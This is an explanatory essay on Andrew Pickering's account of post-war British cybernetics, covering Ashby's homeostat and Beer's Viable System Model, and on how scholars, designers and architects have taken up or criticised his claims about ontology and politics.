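# Andrew Pickering's influence on the revival of interest in cybernetics

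## What did Pickering say British cybernetics was?

Andrew Pickering is a British sociologist and historian of science. His book *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) presented the cybernetics of post-war Britain as a lost alternative to modern science. People in science studies, media theory, design, architecture and management have since adopted, altered or rejected that account.

Cybernetics is the study of control, communication and feedback in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener popularized the word in 1948, taking it from the Greek for "steersman". The standard example is a thermostat, which switches the heating on when a room gets cold and off again once the heating has warmed it. The Macy conferences, held in New York from 1946 to 1953, drew engineers, anthropologists and mathematicians to the subject. Pickering's account of Britain concentrates on four people: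 Grey Walter, a brain researcher who built small mobile robots he called tortoises; Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist; Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management; and Gordon Pask, who built interactive machines for the arts and for teaching. He also includes Gregory Bateson, who brought cybernetics to the study of schizophrenia, and the psychiatrist R. D. Laing.

The field declined after the 1960s. In a 2014 keynote that Technology and Society published, Pickering argued that robotics, complexity theory, architecture and psychiatry all have branches that descend from it, but that the people in them have lost touch with one another because the worldview they once shared has faded. By 2025, in *Pickering's Cybernetics*, a talk to the Cybernetics Society, he called the field a backwater. He attributes this partly to cyberneticians never having secured what he calls a social basis, a regular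 home in universities and similar bodies. Fazi, reviewing the book in *Cybernetics in Action*, points to the colossal sums that went into digital computing in the meantime. Pickering is not a neutral observer. In *Sketches of Another Future*, a talk of November 2010, he said that he had "gone native" among the cyberneticians and wanted to contribute to their science as well as describe it.

### Performance before knowledge

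Pickering earned a doctorate in particle physics at University College London, then joined the Science Studies Unit at Edinburgh in the late 1970s. There he moved into science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make and use science and technology. *Constructing Quarks* (1984) was a sociological history of particle physics. *The Mangle of Practice* (1995) argued that a student of science should look first at what scientists and their equipment do, and then at scientific knowledge. All his later work builds on this idea.

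His usual example, retold in *Being in an environment* (2013), is Donald Glaser's development of the bubble chamber, an instrument for particle physics. Glaser would build a set-up, stand back and film what it did, rebuild it based on what he saw, and watch again, until he had a working chamber. Pickering calls this back and forth a dance of agency, in which people act, things respond, and both change. "Agency" here means doing something that has consequences. It doesn't require intentions, so rocks and bubble chambers have it as well as people.

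An ontology is an account of what the world is like and what it contains, rather than of how we know it. In Pickering's performative ontology, the whole world is like Glaser's laboratory. People and things act on one another, and the world can never be fully known and can always surprise us.

Theory tells physicists a good deal about what equipment to build, but the equipment does not always behave as they expect. Pickering (2023), in an article on the minimal sense of agency as simply "doing something", gives an example from his own research. From the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, physicists searched for free quarks by levitating grains of graphite, and later small steel cylinders, in a magnetic field and applying an electric field across them. A response that implied a third of an electron's charge would have counted as evidence for a quark. The samples repeatedly behaved in ways that the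 experimenters' models of their instruments did not allow. At one stage the team got credible results by moving the metal plates further apart, although theory indicated that the plates should be as close together as possible.

Pickering concludes that knowledge is parasitic on action. The levitation case gives firmer support to a weaker claim, that theory left the experimenters with plenty to find out by trying things. They eventually built reliable levitation systems. Pickering calls such successes "islands of stability", arrangements in which surprise recedes for a time. He regards these islands as rare and thinks people can always fall off them.

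Pickering calls modern science representational, meaning that it builds a correct description or model of the world, which engineers then use to act on the world. He recalls a colleague at the University of Illinois who opened a course by calculating how many people the earth can support from the area of arable land, its yield and what one person needs. The calculation depends on somebody knowing all the chains of cause and effect. Pickering contrasts this with a Japanese method of erosion control, in which a forest engineer builds a small dam or two, waits to see how the valley responds, and only then decides on the next. In the passage he quotes, however, the engineer studies the valley first, so the difference is one of degree.

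Pickering places British cybernetics on the performative side, and he begins with its picture of the brain. The cyberneticians thought of the brain as an organ that helps a body act, and above all adapt to situations it has never met, whereas academics tend to think of it as an organ of knowledge that stores representations of the world. "The brain is not a thinking machine, it is an acting machine," Ashby wrote in 1948. To study such a brain, they built adaptive machines, which change their own behaviour until they cope with an environment they have no description of. In 1959 Beer defined cybernetics as the science of "exceedingly complex systems", which are too complicated or changeable for anyone to understand fully. Pickering recast this as a science of the unknowable, a phrase he had already used as the title of a 2006 paper on Beer.

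### Ashby's homeostat

The adaptive machine that matters most to Pickering is the homeostat, which Ashby built in his spare time and demonstrated in 1948. Ashby (1952) describes it in detail in *Design for a Brain*.

It has four units. On top of each sits a pivoted magnet that can swing to either side of a central position, and the unit puts out a current proportional to the swing. Each unit sends its current to the other three and receives theirs. The incoming currents run through coils that push the magnet one way or the other, so every magnet moves the others and they move it in return. Each connection has two settings, a direction (which way a given current pushes) and a strength. When the motion is heavily damped, the first magnet moves roughly according to

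dx₁/dt = k(a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄)

where x₁ to x₄ are the deviations of the four magnets from centre, k is a constant, and a₁₂, for example, combines the direction and strength of the link from unit 2 to unit 1. The term a₁₁ is the unit's feedback on itself. The other three magnets follow the same pattern.

Some sets of values for the a's make the machine stable, so that if one magnet is pushed aside, the currents bring it back to the centre. Others make the magnets swing outwards faster and faster. The designer of a thermostat chooses the right connections in advance, but Ashby used four stepping switches, one to a unit, to set them. Each switch had twenty-five positions, with values he had taken from a published table of random numbers. The four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

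Each magnet also has a limit, at about 45 degrees from the centre. If the current combination is unstable, sooner or later a magnet passes its limit and closes a relay, which moves that unit's switch to its next position. This changes the values and so the way the magnets push one another. The switch keeps stepping until a combination brings all four magnets back inside their limits and the relays open. Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable, because it changes its own connections until it is stable.

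In one recorded run, Ashby linked two units of his homeostat and then reversed one connection by hand. The magnets swung out of range, the switch moved once, and the first new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, the switch had to move three times. Pickering (2014) reports in *Islands of Stability* that four fully connected units could settle within a couple of seconds. That is too little time to try all 390,625 combinations, so a fair share of them must be stable, and the machine stops at the first stable one it reaches.

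The machine works without a model of its surroundings. Each unit has a limit, a switch and a supply of alternative settings, but no record of what the other units are doing or why its magnet has swung too far. In a 2022 interview for The Santiago Boys, Pickering contrasts the machine with a conventional robot, which forms a representation of the world and uses it to plan its actions. Ashby also tried complications he had not thought of while building the machine. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, switched, and settled into a new combination of settings. It became unstable again when he removed the fibre, so the new settings had worked only with the fibre in place.

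He compared the homeostat with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. An ordinary automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round will roll the plane further and further. A homeostat in its place would do the same only until the roll reached the limit, and would then switch settings until its corrections worked.

### What Pickering adds to Ashby

Ashby offered the homeostat as an objective test of his reasoning about mechanisms. His larger thesis was that living things adapt by the same principle. He compared the machine with a single-celled pond creature that tries one reaction after another to a cloud of irritating particles, and with a rat that thrashes about until it hits the pedal that stops the electric shocks. He considered all of them determinate systems, meaning that each would do the same thing twice if started twice from the same state. The positions of the homeostat's four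 magnets and four switches are enough to determine what it does next. Ashby copied the values wired into the switches from a random table, but the switches stepped through them in order.

Pickering sees the same machine as ontological theatre, his term for a machine or artwork that shows people a picture of the world in action. A clockwork model of the planets shows a predictable, Newtonian universe. Linked homeostats, in his reading, show a universe of systems that have no information about one another and can only act, respond and adapt. In a 2007 essay, *Ontological Theatre*, he used the term in two senses. Pask's projects display such a picture, and they are also examples of how one might live and work if one believed it. Pickering calls the picture nonmodern, a word from the French sociologist Bruno Latour for thought and practice that do not separate people from things.

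None of this is in Ashby's description of his machine. Ashby shows that a fully specified mechanism can adapt. Pickering takes the mechanism as an image of a world that nobody could fully specify, and he has since acknowledged that he constructed the ontology he ascribes to the whole group. The 2023 article also concedes that the machine falls short of this image, because each unit has only twenty-five states and its search is therefore "a sawn-off version of emergence". By emergence, Pickering means the appearance of unpredictable novelty.

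The same article places the homeostat on a scale of agency. The quark-search apparatus does things but has no goal. A thermostat has a goal because its parts form a closed loop with the room, but all the surprises come from outside, in the weather. Walter's tortoises surprised their own builder. The homeostat actively searches for a way of coping, while the thermostat only responds. Some philosophers of biology, including Daniel Nicholson, would object to giving the thermostat a goal, because they hold that organisms have purposes of their own and machines have only purposes that come from outside. Pickering finds it strained to deny that thermostats and homeostats have a purpose, but he accepts that organisms differ from these machines in other ways, such as organising themselves.

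### From the machines to "another future"

Ashby considered two ways of linking his units, and Pickering's politics depends on the difference. In a symmetric arrangement, every unit can change its settings, and all of them adapt to one another. In an asymmetric one, the settings of one unit stay fixed and the rest must adapt to it. Ashby thought of psychiatric treatment as asymmetric. The doctor does not change, and the patient passes through one upheaval after another until something like normality results. Ashby imagined a "Blitz therapy" of LSD, hypnosis and electroshock to drive the process. Pickering acknowledges this and says that such a cybernetics could justify any existing hierarchy. He wants to revive the symmetric projects, such as Kingsley Hall, the London commune where Laing's circle lived alongside people in psychosis and prescribed no drugs or electroshock. In Pickering's reading,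 Beer's schemes for organisations and Pask's designs for adaptable buildings were also symmetric.

Set out as premises and a conclusion, his argument runs as follows.

1. The world is made up of systems that nobody can fully know, because they are too complex or keep changing.
2. Modern science and engineering treat the world as knowable and try to command it by way of models. Sometimes this works, but it can end in disaster, as when Hurricane Katrina destroyed much of New Orleans.
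3. The British cyberneticians shared a different ontology, and built machines and institutions that cope with the unknown by acting and adapting.
4. What people take the world to be like makes a difference to what they build and how they live.
5. Since the future is unknowable, the more ways of doing things people have to hand, the better they can adapt.
6. Therefore the cybernetic projects are models for another future, a different way of living and building, and are worth reviving.

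Pickering takes his terms for the two ways of life from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Enframing" is the endless imposition of ready-made plans on materials and people, and "revealing" is an openness to what the world has to offer. He does not think anyone can or should give up enframing altogether. In his conclusion, he asks for a second approach alongside modern science, which is much easier to defend than a replacement for it.

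The homeostat supports the third premise but little else. Ashby's determinism is a problem for the claim that the cyberneticians shared an ontology of the unknowable. It is less of a problem for the conclusion, since people can use a machine as a model without adopting its maker's philosophy. The larger projects are a harder test because few of them lasted long. Kingsley Hall closed in 1970, and the Fun Palace, an adaptable building Pask worked on, was never built.

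Pickering values projects such as Occupy and Kingsley Hall because their members adapt to one another as equals, but his own evidence suggests that this also makes them hard to keep going. In *Islands of Stability* he takes up Ashby's question of how long larger sets of homeostats would need to settle. For a hundred fully connected units, fifty representing a brain and fifty its world, the answer was many times the age of the universe. Since people do manage to adapt within a lifetime, Ashby inferred that the parts of the brain and the world must be only sparsely connected. Pickering applied the result to politics. In the Occupy movement, where everyone could have a say and react to everyone else, he saw groups that could never settle. He found the same at Kingsley Hall, whose founders fell out over whether the commune needed a medical director.

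## What have science studies, new materialism and media theory done with his account?

*The Cybernetic Brain* appeared when people in STS were already writing a good deal about ontology. Much of the field's earlier work had dealt with knowledge and how scientists come to accept something as a fact. *Turning to ontology in STS?* (2013) found that references to "ontology" in the field had increased since 1989. Anthropologists were making a similar move. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ontological turn, the*, some had grown dissatisfied with "culture" as an explanation of human differences and begun to ask what it would mean for there to be different worlds.

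Pickering (2017), in *The Ontological Turn*, placed his own work beside both movements. He proposed an ontology of "decentred becoming", in which neither people nor things stand at the centre and both keep changing. He wanted it to make room for the many ontologies that scholars find among scientists and in nonmodern societies. He connected it to them through his idea of islands of stability, which are arrangements that hold for a time. A physics laboratory and a nonmodern way of life can each be such an island, and neither has to be the whole truth about the world.

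There was probably no single turn to ontology for Pickering to join. *Turning to ontology in STS?* describes many small movements with no shared understanding of ontology. In *The wrong bin bag*, their introduction to a 2013 special issue of *Social Studies of Science*, Woolgar and Lezaun asked in what sense anyone could speak of a turn at all. Critics went further, and some objected that the new work did not differ fundamentally from social constructivism, the older view that social processes shape what counts as scientific fact. Woolgar and Lezaun replied in *Missing the (question) mark?* (2015). They contrasted the STS slogan "it could be otherwise", which goes with caution about declaring what reality is like, with a motto from anthropology, "it actually is otherwise".

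Pickering's position is bolder than most in science and technology studies. He thinks the world really is a place of endless surprise, and he values British cybernetics because its members actually did things differently. But if many ontologies deserve to be taken seriously, he needs a reason for treating his own as the one that accounts for the rest.

### What did people borrow?

Pickering argued, in answer to the other theorists, that a new ontology should lead to something practical. In an essay that the blogger dmf (2014) reposted in *Producing Another World, Andrew Pickering*, he credits Bruno Latour and Michel Callon with leading the way in STS and then asks, "so what?" Cybernetics gave him working examples of what might follow from the ontology, which he had developed first. *New Ontologies* (Pickering, 2008), an essay revised by October 2006, extended the ideas of *The Mangle of Practice*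 through the paintings of Piet Mondrian and Willem de Kooning, which he took as icons of contrasting ways of being in the world.

New materialism is a movement in the humanities that treats matter as active. Bacchi (2020), in *WPR new materialism and onto politically oriented research*, describes its theorists as holding that recognising the agency of objects is politically important. Pickering had given objects agency in *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), fifteen years before his cybernetics book, so a new materialist who cites him for the dance of agency may have no interest in cybernetics. In 2025, to show how many scholars care about such questions, he gave the citation count of *The Mangle of Practice*, nearly 7,000.

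Some borrowings from the 2010 book are slight. Carrigan (2019), in *Cybernetics as a way of life*, quoted Pickering's description of cybernetics as a "form of life" that people practised in hospitals, businesses and theatres as well as in universities. He said it captured what fascinated him about the early British sociologists, but he did not take up Pickering's discussion of machines or ontology. *The Nonmodern Ontological Theatre* (2018), a review in the journal *Constructivist Foundations*, engages with the book's argument and presents Pickering's ontology of cybernetics as a challenge to modern ways of producing knowledge. A review eight years after publication shows interest in the book, but it is only weak evidence that anyone was using the idea in their own research.

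### Yuk Hui and the nationality of cybernetics

In media theory and the philosophy of technology, the most prominent acknowledgement of Pickering's work comes from the philosopher Yuk Hui. In the anthology *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, Hui (2024) objects to histories that confine cybernetics to a few American scientists, or add only some recently rediscovered French thinkers. He names Slava Gerovitch's history of Soviet cybernetics and Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* as good examples of how to go beyond this. The anthology broadens the history further, with chapters on Poland, China, Latin America and Japan.

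Yet Hui calls it futile to assign cybernetics a nationality. Its founders meant it to be a universal science, whose principles would hold for any animal, machine or society. He adds that a universal science still has to be "placed" somewhere, or it remains what Hegel called an abstract universal. Gerovitch's chapter, for example, describes how American and Soviet artificial intelligence researchers both believed they were looking for universal mechanisms of thought, but drew on what seemed normal in their own countries. Their ideas of shopping, for instance, differed because Americans chose among many products while Soviet shoppers stood in line.

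This gives some reason to question the phrase "British cybernetics". Pickering's chapter in the anthology is titled "Cybernetics in Britain", though he keeps the older phrase in the text. He writes there that this branch is set apart by the central place of Ashby's homeostat and of couplings like those between its units. That is a difference of method, and researchers anywhere could adopt the same method; Beer's largest project was in Chile. "British" is an adequate label for where most of these people lived, but it explains little about why they worked as they did.

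The chapter also takes up Hui's own concept of cosmotechnics, the idea that different forms of technology belong with different pictures of the cosmos. Pickering's clearest example is biological computing. Beer and Pask hoped to manage a factory with living systems, such as a pond's ecosystem, because a pond already adapts to changes around it. Conventional computing, by contrast, depends on controlling silicon precisely. Beer and Pask's project faded out in the early 1960s because nobody found a practical way to make an ecosystem respond to a factory's variables.

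Pickering recognizes that hardware can't fully explain the difference between cybernetic and conventional robots, since they used many of the same components. He concludes that the difference depends on how the components are arranged. The same sensors and motors can serve a robot that maps a knowable world or a robot that explores an unknown one.

His main new case is the Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, completed in 1963. Downstream of the dam, sandbanks began to disappear and native species came under threat. In 1983 the reservoir nearly overflowed, and engineers released a great deal of water in desperation. The flood unexpectedly rebuilt some of the sandbanks. They soon began to erode again, but the surprise led to a programme of deliberate floods, in which the operators release water, see how the river responds and adjust the next release. They found that they could more or less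 maintain the sandbanks by timing the releases to coincide with natural floods on two tributaries below the dam, which bring down sediment that the released water carries along.

Pickering reads this as people and a river searching together for an equilibrium, like linked homeostats. It is a good example of learning by doing. It also relies on existing knowledge, since the timing makes sense only to somebody who knows where the sediment comes from. The operators can change their plans and the river can change its course or its sediment load, but only the operators choose what counts as success.

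Pickering cites Lisa Asplen's chapter in *The Mangle in Practice*, a 2008 collection he edited with Keith Guzik, for this case. The chapter's title describes environmental managers as "living the mangle". So one of the more substantial uses of Pickering's ideas starts from his 1995 book, and Pickering himself later gave the case a cybernetic reading.

Hui makes less use of Pickering than the praise suggests. His introduction compliments Pickering, summarizes his chapter and cites him once more, in a note on art as a way to a new theory of knowledge. Hui's argument draws on Heidegger, Bateson and the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. The clearest borrowing in the volume is by Pickering, whose chapter uses Hui's cosmotechnics.

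### A science of control?

Critics have attacked the word "control" ever since Wiener used it to define cybernetics. *The Cybernetic Hypothesis* (2001), by the French collective Tiqqun, is one of the harshest attacks. Tiqqun regards cybernetics as a technique of government that treats living things and societies as systems to program and reprogram. Hui agrees that cybernetics in politics tends to produce police states and surveillance societies, but he thinks the critique leaves out much of what cybernetics could be.

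Pickering replies in the anthology that the worry is fair when it concerns Wiener, whose model was the thermostat. But he argues that nobody can control an exceedingly complex system that way. People can at most get along with it, in a give and take that Pask called "conversation". Pickering says this is what control meant in British cybernetics, and that critics of authoritarian cybernetics ought to welcome it. Fazi is sympathetic to this reply in *Cybernetics in Action*. She suggests that the Situationists, the radical artists and writers who attacked cybernetics in the 1960s, may have relied on the same misplaced idea of control.

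The reply works against anyone who thinks all cybernetics is command from above, but it is weaker against Tiqqun. Hui points out that cybernetics introduced a new kind of technocracy that gives up the top-down approach and welcomes irregularity. A government or company can steer people by adapting to them. Pask's Musicolour machine turned a musician's playing into a light show and stopped responding when the playing became repetitive, so the musician had to try something new. This is charming in a concert hall, but an advertiser might want the same feature for other reasons, and neither use would require anyone to give orders.

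Hui describes China's one-child policy as implicitly an application of cybernetics. Pickering doesn't have to defend that, because his case concerns one branch of the field. In his 2025 talk, he allowed that cybernetics "can be police-science". He appealed to the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, whose 1980s essay presented the cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, as both a product of the military-industrial complex and a sign of a better future. This defence is more modest than the one in the anthology, because it makes the politics of cybernetics depend on what people do with it.

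### Hayek, the Navy and the computer

Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, raised different objections in his review of the book, as Goodwin reports in *Is the Network a Brain?*, his own review for the journal *boundary 2*. Mirowski notes that the US Office of Naval Research funded Pask, supposedly an anti-establishment figure, for fifteen years. He accuses Pickering of ignoring the computer, which Mirowski considers the emblematic object of the cybernetic worldview. He also compares Beer with Friedrich Hayek, the economist and defender of free markets, and says that Pickering refuses to address the resemblance.

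Pickering had answered one version of the military charge in the book itself. He calls it a "doctrine of original sin" and replies, in words that Fazi quotes, that "sciences are not tainted forever by the moral circumstances of their birth." He adds that the British branch came out of psychiatry, though that isn't an innocent origin either, given the "Blitz therapy" that Ashby imagined. His general principle is sound. Ashby built the homeostat from Royal Air Force bomb-control units, but that has no bearing on what we can learn from it. The principle only covers a science's origins, however, so Pask's fifteen years of naval funding need a separate answer, such as evidence that the Navy's interests did not shape what he built.

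Pickering seems to have left out the computer deliberately, since he set out to recover other kinds of machine. Goodwin notes that this passes over the strand of cybernetics that Stewart Brand, influenced by Bateson, helped carry into the Californian counterculture. He sees clear parallels between that strand and the libertarian rhetoric of Silicon Valley, and says that Pickering recognises the connection but does not pursue it. If Goodwin is right, part of the future Pickering describes has already arrived, but without the politics he hoped for. Goodwin still thought the book's more optimistic view deserved to be taken seriously, though he reports that the technology critic Evgeny Morozov called the book "awful".

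Mirowski's most damaging objection concerns Hayek. Goodwin found Hayek's name in neither Pickering's index nor his reference list. Beer and Hayek did not shape each other's thinking, but they started from similar premises. Beer imagined a firm that would adapt to changing circumstances like an organism, without human managers. Hayek argued that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered through an economy, and that prices coordinate people who each know only a small part of it. Lewis (2016) reports that several commentators, including Mirowski, believe cybernetics helped shape Hayek's account of mind and market from the late 1940s. Hayek accepted something close to Pickering's first premise, that the world contains systems too complex for anyone to know fully, and concluded in favour of the market. Pickering's remark about origins doesn't address this problem.

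### What kind of claim is the ontology?

Fazi has philosophical doubts about *The Cybernetic Brain*. She points out that the book never mentions metaphysics, and that its "ontology" seems to be more a way of thinking about how to deal with things than a theory of what exists. Pickering relies largely on his examples to show the difference between ontology and epistemology, the theory of knowledge. He says little about how performance changes the nature of the thing performing.

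Fazi also notices that action in the book is always directed at something else, as in a conversation. A homeostat responds to its neighbours, and a musician responds to the machine. The account is meant to remove people from the centre, but Fazi thinks it risks describing matter as if it were people talking, and so missing what is not human about it.

In the 2025 talk, Pickering defined his ontology as a vision of how the world is and "what sort of stuff it's made of". This is clearer, but "unknowable" is still ambiguous. Beer's "exceedingly complex" covered both complication, which concerns the limits of the knower, and constant change, which concerns the world. Pickering's claim must rest on constant change to be ontological, but Ashby's homeostats, the machines he relies on most, are determinate. At most, their complication makes them unknowable.

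Fazi also observed that, by the time she was writing, embodiment and situated knowledge had become standard topics in cognitive science, and theories of performance were prominent in cultural and media studies. She saw signs that the performative view was becoming a new orthodoxy, though one far less established than the representational view it opposed. This makes Pickering's influence on those fields hard to measure, since scholars who wrote about bodies and materials after 2010 could have found the ideas in many places. Fazi was also unconvinced by the strict opposition between representing and performing, because there can be reasoning in what people do.

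### "I made up my own story"

In 2025 Pickering told the Cybernetics Society that his search for the common essence of Ashby, Walter, Beer, Pask and Bateson had been a "mad project". He said that cybernetics has no more of an essence than physics does, and that each of the five men was doing his own thing. "I made up my own story of what they had in common," he said, and it included only some of their work. None of them had used the word "ontology". He still defended the story, saying that it goes deeper than the writings he took it from, connects the projects that fascinate him and suggests new ones.

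Historians often describe people in terms those people never used, and they can reasonably do so, just as an economic historian can find inflation in a society with no word for it. The problem here is Pickering's selection of works. If he chose those that fitted and left out others, they would naturally share a common thread. To show that the thread is more than a product of his selection, he would need to examine the work he set aside, or cyberneticians he did not include, and explain why the pattern stops where it does.

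Pickering's concession most weakens the seemingly safe premise that what people take the world to be like affects what they build. The cyberneticians were supposed to be the evidence for it. If Pickering, a sociologist writing decades later, largely constructed the ontology himself, it can't be what led Ashby to build the homeostat or Walter his tortoises. Beer is a partial exception, since his definition of cybernetics comes close to this ontology, as Pickering says.

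His conclusion holds up better, as it did despite Ashby's determinism. The Colorado floods are worth studying whether or not anyone calls them cybernetic. But each project then has to succeed on its own merits, without support from the others as expressions of a single worldview. The picture of a world always in the making is also not unique to cybernetics. Alfred North Whitehead and other process philosophers had worked it out earlier, and Pickering's own favourite illustration of it is a physicist building a bubble chamber.

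### From ontology to politics

Pickering also wants the ontology to support a politics. In the closing pages of *The Cybernetic Brain*, he writes that the symmetric version of cybernetics implies respect for others, "not because respect is nice but because the world is that way". On this view, we have to get along with people and things we can never fully know or control.

The inference has a gap, because someone who can't fully know a neighbour may respect him, but may also watch him closely or build a wall. Hayek responded to the limits of knowledge by recommending markets. Hui observes that cybernetics could serve socialist, communist or "anarcho-neoliberal" management. Pickering acknowledges that even Beer's project in Chile, which he admires, let the upper levels of the system monitor the lower ones.

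Scholars have raised similar doubts about the ontological turn as a whole. In *Why political ontology must be experimentalized*, Marres (2013) found that the move from epistemology to ontology in STS had been inconclusive for the study of democracy. *Ontological anthropology and the deferral of critique*, which draws on fieldwork about Indigenous peoples and about oil and gas, argues that talk of ontology often narrows what researchers treat as a legitimate concern. Its complaint about anthropologists who look to the future could apply to Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain: Sketches of Another Future*, since readers may admire the sketches and neglect present conflicts.

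Pickering's political conclusions depend mostly on his preference for symmetric arrangements, which needs a justification separate from his ontology. He could argue that people should have a say in what affects them, but that respectable moral principle doesn't follow from an account of what the world is made of. The ontology can still rule out some policies, such as a fixed plan for a river when nobody can predict how it will respond. It doesn't settle how much electricity to give up for the sake of the sandbanks, or who should decide.

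## How have designers, architects and management cyberneticians responded to him?

Pickering told the Cybernetics Society in 2025 that he had hoped readers of *The Cybernetic Brain* would invent cybernetic projects of their own. Designers, architects and management consultants seem the most likely to do so, since they make things or reorganise firms for a living. Two of the book's main figures, Pask and Beer, had already worked in these fields.

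### Design without a blueprint

Pask's projects interest Pickering because they leave part of the outcome open. In Musicolour, musicians and lights adapted to each other, and the Fun Palace would have applied the same idea to a building. The architect Cedric Price and the theatre director Joan Littlewood planned the Fun Palace in the 1960s as an arts centre that visitors could keep rearranging. Some credit the unbuilt design with preparing the way for the Pompidou Centre in Paris.

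Pickering's interview for The Santiago Boys covers a stranger experiment by Beer and Pask. They applied voltages to electrodes in a chemical cell, and metal threads grew between the electrodes along routes that depended on the pattern of voltages. When a cell responded to an input in a way they liked, they rewarded it, which encouraged that kind of growth. They connected one cell to a microphone and trained it to respond to different sound frequencies, so it acquired a rudimentary ear that nobody had designed.

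In his chapter on Beer, Pickering develops this into a contrast between two ideas of design. A conventional engineer works out what will achieve a result and arranges inert materials to that specification. Beer complained that if you start with a lot of parts, "we have got to design the damn thing". He preferred to look for a material or a living system that already did something useful and bring it into the project.

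Pickering describes this as faith in the agency of matter. He suggests that some piece of nature can probably help with whatever we want to do. The ear is good evidence for this, but Beer's failure to get a pond to manage a factory counts against it. Even with the ear, Beer and Pask had given up designing only the device, and they still had to design its training by choosing the electrodes, the reward and the response they wanted.

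### *Design Ltd.* and the case against IBM

Cabitza and Simone (2012), two researchers in Milan, applied this argument to office software in *Design Ltd*. They start from the estimate that between half and two-thirds of information systems projects fail. They suspect the cause is a separate design phase, in which analysts meet users, draw formal models of their work and specify a system before anyone builds it.

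They trace this practice to the 1950s and 1960s, when IBM and its customers were struggling with the growing complexity of mainframes. Design became something vendors could sell along with the hardware. It also separated the experts, who could read the diagrams, from the users, who could not.

Cabitza and Simone then ask whether things could have gone differently, and take their answer from Pickering. In the same years, Beer and Pask worked on the same problem as IBM, how to improve the management of large organisations, but they used biological computing and feedback instead of models. The paper quotes Pickering's view that a firm needs to adapt to its environment more than it needs a correct representation of it.

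They propose that the people who use a system should build it. An office worker would put together simple components, try the result and change it as the work changed, with no prior model. Computing professionals would help only when asked.

Cabitza and Simone make real use of Pickering's ideas. He supplies the historical alternative to IBM that their argument needs, and his contrast between representation and performance fits the rest of the paper. But they also rely on complexity theory, other writers about performance, and the figure of the *bricoleur*, who makes do with whatever is to hand.

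Cabitza and Simone also alter the idea by giving users the part of the designer's work that Beer expected lively materials to do. Their components can be as inert as any other software, and somebody has to design them. Cabitza and Simone accept this when they call for an environment designed to let people do without design.

The evidence for the proposal is thin. Cabitza and Simone say they are not trying to prove that design causes the failures. They also raise the objection that cybernetic management lost, while conventional computing gave the world fast and reliable logistics. They reply that nobody can know how Beer's ideas would have changed Western firms. That is fair, but it means the history shows only that people had conceived of an alternative, not that it would have worked.

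### Invitations and reading lists

Architects have also invited Pickering to write for them. Pickering (2025) wrote *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene* for the online publication e-flux Architecture, and the Lisbon Architecture Triennale's *Andrew Pickering* page lists him as an essayist for its seventh edition. Both reflect a single invitation, since Palmesino and Rönnskog (2025), in *Editorial*, describe the e-flux series as a collaboration with the Triennale, whose seventh edition they curated.

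The essay begins with a talk Bateson gave in London in 1967. Bateson described nature as a web of feedback loops that nobody can control through simple cause and effect. The pesticide DDT, for example, killed insects as intended but also killed songbirds. Bateson concluded that people must think differently. Pickering thinks they must also act differently, by finding out what nature tends to do and fitting their actions to it. He calls this "acting with" the world, rather than acting on it.

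The Colorado floods are again his main example, but others are closer to an architect's work. In the Dutch "Room for the River" project, engineers removed some dykes along the Rhine or moved them back, so the land could absorb minor floods. Farmers there live on raised platforms and use the floodplain around them. In Japan after the Second World War, Masanobu Fukuoka spent years trying ways to grow crops without ploughing, weeding or chemicals. He settled on scattering the straw from the last harvest and timing overlapping crops to suit the weather.

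Pickering (2025) discusses these cases at length in *Acting with the World*, which he presented in his talk to the Cybernetics Society as his own attempt at a new cybernetic project. His interpretation is new, but other people had already done the practical work, mostly without cybernetics. Native Americans, for instance, moved with the floods of the Mississippi before anyone built levees there. Such cases make it plausible that acting with nature can succeed. Pickering hoped his readers would find new ways of doing it, but the cases don't show that knowing about cybernetics helps anyone do that.

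Pickering's work is also used in design teaching. Hugh Dubberly, a California designer, co-teaches UC Berkeley's *Design Frameworks Course* (2026), and his course website includes the text of Pickering's 2025 talk. In *An introduction to Frameworks*, Dubberly (2026) tells students they will read 26 articles or excerpts and draw a concept map of each. Mapping a text requires closer reading than citing it in passing, but Pickering is only one of many authors on the list.

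Cybernetics also reached design teaching independently of Pickering. According to the *Course Syllabus* from the School of Visual Arts in New York, the school's course on cybernetics and design grew out of Dubberly and Paul Pangaro's joint teaching at Stanford. Pangaro had studied with Pask, so he knew Pask's ideas firsthand.

### Beer's firm in an unknowable world

Beer came to cybernetics from operational research, the use of scientific methods to make factories and other operations run efficiently. He classed systems as simple, complex or exceedingly complex. A window catch is simple and a digital computer is complex, and he thought ordinary science could deal with both. His three examples of exceedingly complex systems were the brain, the economy and the company. A company has to survive changes that nobody can forecast, so Beer thought it needed something like an adaptive brain.

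By 1960 Beer had partly simulated such a company at a steel-rolling mill. His team turned nineteen kinds of data, such as tons bought and cash in the bank, into twelve daily measures, six of the mill and six of its economic surroundings. An artificial brain, based on Ashby's homeostat, was supposed to keep searching for a state that suited both. Beer wanted a living system to do this job. He fed iron filings to water fleas so that they would respond to magnets, but the water filled up with tiny magnets and the experiment failed. Meanwhile, the mill's managers did the job themselves.

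In the Viable System Model, which Beer published in 1972, managers kept that role. The model copies the human nervous system and has five levels.

1. System One consists of the operating divisions, which mostly run themselves, as the heart and lungs do.
2. System Two connects the divisions and damps down conflicts between them.
3. System Three uses models of production to spot problems, and can move resources from one division to another.
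4. System Four gathers information about the outside world and runs simulations of what major decisions might lead to.
5. System Five is the most senior management, which has a vision of the firm and its future.

Systems Four and Five are supposed to veto each other's proposals until one is acceptable to both, much as two homeostats unsettle each other until both are stable. Pickering reads the whole model as a way for a firm to adapt to a world it cannot know.

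The models in Systems Three and Four represent the world, which is an obvious difficulty for this reading. Pickering acknowledges this in his paper on Beer, but replies that System Three discards almost all the information it receives and that managers must keep revising the models as the predictions fail. Beer spoke of plans as "continuously aborting". But conventional forecasters revise their models too. Beer's scheme differs from theirs more in how readily it allows for error and how many people can object to a decision than in whether it uses representations.

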